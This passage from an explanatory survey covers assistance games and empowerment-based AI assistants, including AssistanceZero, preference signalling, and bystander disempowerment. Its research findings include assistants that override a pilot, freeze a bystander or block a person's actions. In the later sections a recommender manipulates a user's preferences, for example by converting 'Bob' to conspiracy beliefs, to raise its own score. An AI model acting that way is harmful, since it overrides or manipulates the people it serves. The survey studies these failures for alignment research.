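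Counting only the reward from the assistant's own actions and adding a training term for placing correct blocks raised its share of the finished house to 7%. The first change means that the two players no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might keep the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from deciding. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go through self-play. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

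- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- what the person is likely to do next

The assistant uses these to search through possible futures. In each one it picks an action, draws the person's action from the fourth output, and scores the step by averaging over the plans it considers possible:

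estimated reward = the sum over θ of p(θ | history) × r(x, u_R, u_H; θ)

If a stone block has a 70% chance of belonging at an empty position, placing it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training moves the network's first output towards the actions that the search favoured and the other three towards what actually happened. An extra loss term keeps the predicted plans from drifting towards the houses the network has seen most recently. The search matters mainly during training, since the finished assistant did just as well without it.

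The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which had an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight models of human players. The two trained only to maximise reward were far too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Those trained only to imitate people were too slow. After 20 minutes, the best of them had finished 71%, while people had finished 95%. The team chose a model that combines imitation with search. It finished 44% after five minutes and 91% after 20.

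The table shows results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 71% | 200 | none |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90% | 245 | none |
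| Imitation with search | Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's work by 21% in the first comparison and by 27% in the second, and more of the house was built. The imitating assistant is a weak comparison because its examples of good help came from only about nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full training on human ratings, which they considered hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left.

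Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a 5-point scale, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. The 0.9-point gap between AssistanceZero and the expert is large on that scale, and the paper's main text calls it sizeable, although one figure caption describes AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert.

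Participants were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response. It arose because the assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the person's plan for the whole wall.

The participants had a complete plan in front of them, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would perform with someone still deciding what to build.

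### When people teach, and what theory can promise

AssistanceZero learns the best response to a simulated person who does not plan around what the assistant will infer. But real people may start choosing actions that show what they want, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains why a robot should expect them to.

In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which already stand on top of each other. The person may want a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one at the side and one on top. A robot that takes actions literally assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must then put the next block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block. If b is the robot's belief in the wide shape,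 a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.2, this raises it to only 0.33, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. Either way, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. This happens whenever b starts below one third, even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes.

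Suppose instead that the robot expects the person to take the robot's reasoning into account. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to start with the top block, because the robot can then be sure of the goal. So if the person starts with a block at the side, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape and completes it, whatever it believed at first.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has at least one action that identifies it, and the person loses nothing by taking that action. The pair then scores as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check whether a game is action-separable in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

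The condition is strict, since a person with ten goals and two available actions can't give each goal its own signal. The proof also covers only people who never err. Under the paper's formulas, with b = 0.2 and the robot's β set to 1, the belief in the wide shape rises to 0.71 if the person's β is 5, but only to 0.31 if the person's β is 1.

Earlier researchers also worried about robots that treat people's actions as lessons when those people aren't teaching. If 80% of people want the tall shape, and those people start with either block at random, this robot gets the shape wrong 40% of the time, twice as often as the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is more responsive, which gives people more control over the outcome. Anyone can get either shape once they know how the robot interprets their moves. No people took part, so we don't know how quickly they would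 work this out.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person and an assistant who meet many times and start without any shared signals. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, the assistant responds to the action, and both see the reward. A joint strategy assigns an action to every preference and a response to every action. With ten preferences and five actions for each partner, there are 5^15 joint strategies, about 30 billion.

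The researchers give learning algorithms for both partners that run in reasonable time. As the number of rounds grows, these algorithms guarantee that the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different, turn out to be the same.

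The 63% is a guaranteed minimum, so pairs may do much better in practice, but progress towards it can be slow. Cutting the remaining shortfall to a tenth of its size takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the partners agree on a codebook beforehand. The guarantee also requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm, which users of a kitchen robot are unlikely to do. It allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does.

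### Giving people more options instead

All of this depends on a human model, which may be wrong in the ways that the previous section described. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that the robot skip inference and increase what the person is able to do. They measure this by *empowerment*:

E(x) = the highest possible value of I(the person's next T actions; the state after them)

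The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces the entropy of the final state. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a room with four closed doors. Door A is too small to walk through, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that wrongly infers that the person wants to go through B opens only B, which doesn't help if they want C. With every door shut, the person can only stay in the room, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B and C raises it to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because the person can now stay, go through B or go through C. Opening A or D as well adds no new outcome, so the robot has no reason to open them.

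In a simulated grid, a robot could free a person trapped by blocks. When the robot inferred the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, a person trapped in the centre always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. When the list didn't include the right goal, the person succeeded in only 55% of trials. The robot sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then stood beside it and gave no further evidence. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps. Empowerment is therefore safer unless the list of goals is short and correct, in which case goal inference is better.

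Du and colleagues also tested the idea in shared autonomy, by having twenty people play Lunar Lander with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so they rewarded the copilot for reaching states from which ten random continuations ended far apart. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot had learned to steady the craft. People agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported feeling more in control, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

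*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much the person's actual choices affect later states, instead of the most they could affect. A neural network estimates this from experience, which makes the method practical in larger tasks. The tests used a simulated partner, not real people, in three Overcooked kitchens. The new assistant scored 72, 8 and 91, compared with 37, 6 and 5 for the earlier empowerment method and 59, 6 and 69 for an assistant that moved at random. The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the random assistant did well enough to suggest that much of the score came from the partner.

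The same paper proves a link between empowerment and reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the robot looks far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × the person's average reward

High empowerment therefore guarantees the person a certain average reward. But the average is over goals spread evenly across every possible state, and the proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach any state. People want very few of a kitchen's possible arrangements, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular arrangement.

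Achieving a goal often means giving up options. The 2024 paper mentions a couple who can travel to fewer places after having a child, and nobody would want a robot to discourage them for that reason. An assistant can partly avoid this problem by leaving the important choices to the person. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a language model that helps programmers completes only predictable text, so the programmer can concentrate on design decisions.

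### The other people in the room

A robot that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant maximised either the user's empowerment or its success at helping with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

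| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant estimated the user's options by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it gained less from freezing the bystander. The objection therefore applies to goal inference at least as much as to empowerment.

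These rates depend on the baseline. In some layouts the bystander started trapped, and an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free them. An assistant that served the user left the bystander trapped. This counts as disempowerment in the table, although many people would call it a failure to help.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight, partly helped the bystander. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sections on hand-written objectives and on driving describe the same problem of choosing how much weight to give other people, except that here the weight applies to people's options instead of their rewards. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving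 AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines power fairly across many people and over time, and allows for people's limited rationality.

### When the robot can change what people want

The robot could also change θ instead of only discovering it. For example, the packing robot could talk the person into going hiking. If the robot judged its work by what the person wanted afterwards, the boots would then be worth 10 for certain instead of 1.2 on average. This goes further than the cars that influenced what other drivers did, because it changes the standard by which people judge the result.

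Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process. The person's θ becomes part of what the system's actions can change:

P(next x, next θ | x, θ, u)

Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 at first, and at 100 once it has changed him. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, three steps of this material total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the system does better by converting him, although the original Bob would never have agreed to it. The converted Bob would want the material even if it meant being converted again, so no policy is best by both the original and the converted Bob's preferences.

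We can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe influence that looks desirable, such as a tutor getting a reluctant pupil to enjoy reading. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections don't count |
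| The person's at the start | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| That of the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on their wishes forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Allows quick influence, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
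| That of one version the designer chooses | Requires someone to choose, and can still push the person away from that version |
| Every version's, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

An assistance game with a fixed θ corresponds to the third row. Even with θ fixed, the assistant can have a reason to change the person, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make them happy. An assistant that serves this initial wish encourages them until they become one, and keeps encouraging them even though they now hate the life.

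Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and gives the system less reason to tolerate early complaints, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. For example, clickbait gets attention now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour exists. They are cautiously optimistic because, even without one, people help friends, pupils and patients whose wishes change, and usually do so in ways that others find acceptable. Their own proposal, in the last row of the table, permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, but in the examples of Bob and the poet the versions disagree.

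Later work addresses parts of the problem. The learning guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allows preferences to change, but they also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can react to earlier rounds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a large set of conversations with AI assistants and finds that some had the potential to disempower the user. It suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may be one cause. A household robot that learned from its owner's reactions would get similar feedback and could act on it for years.
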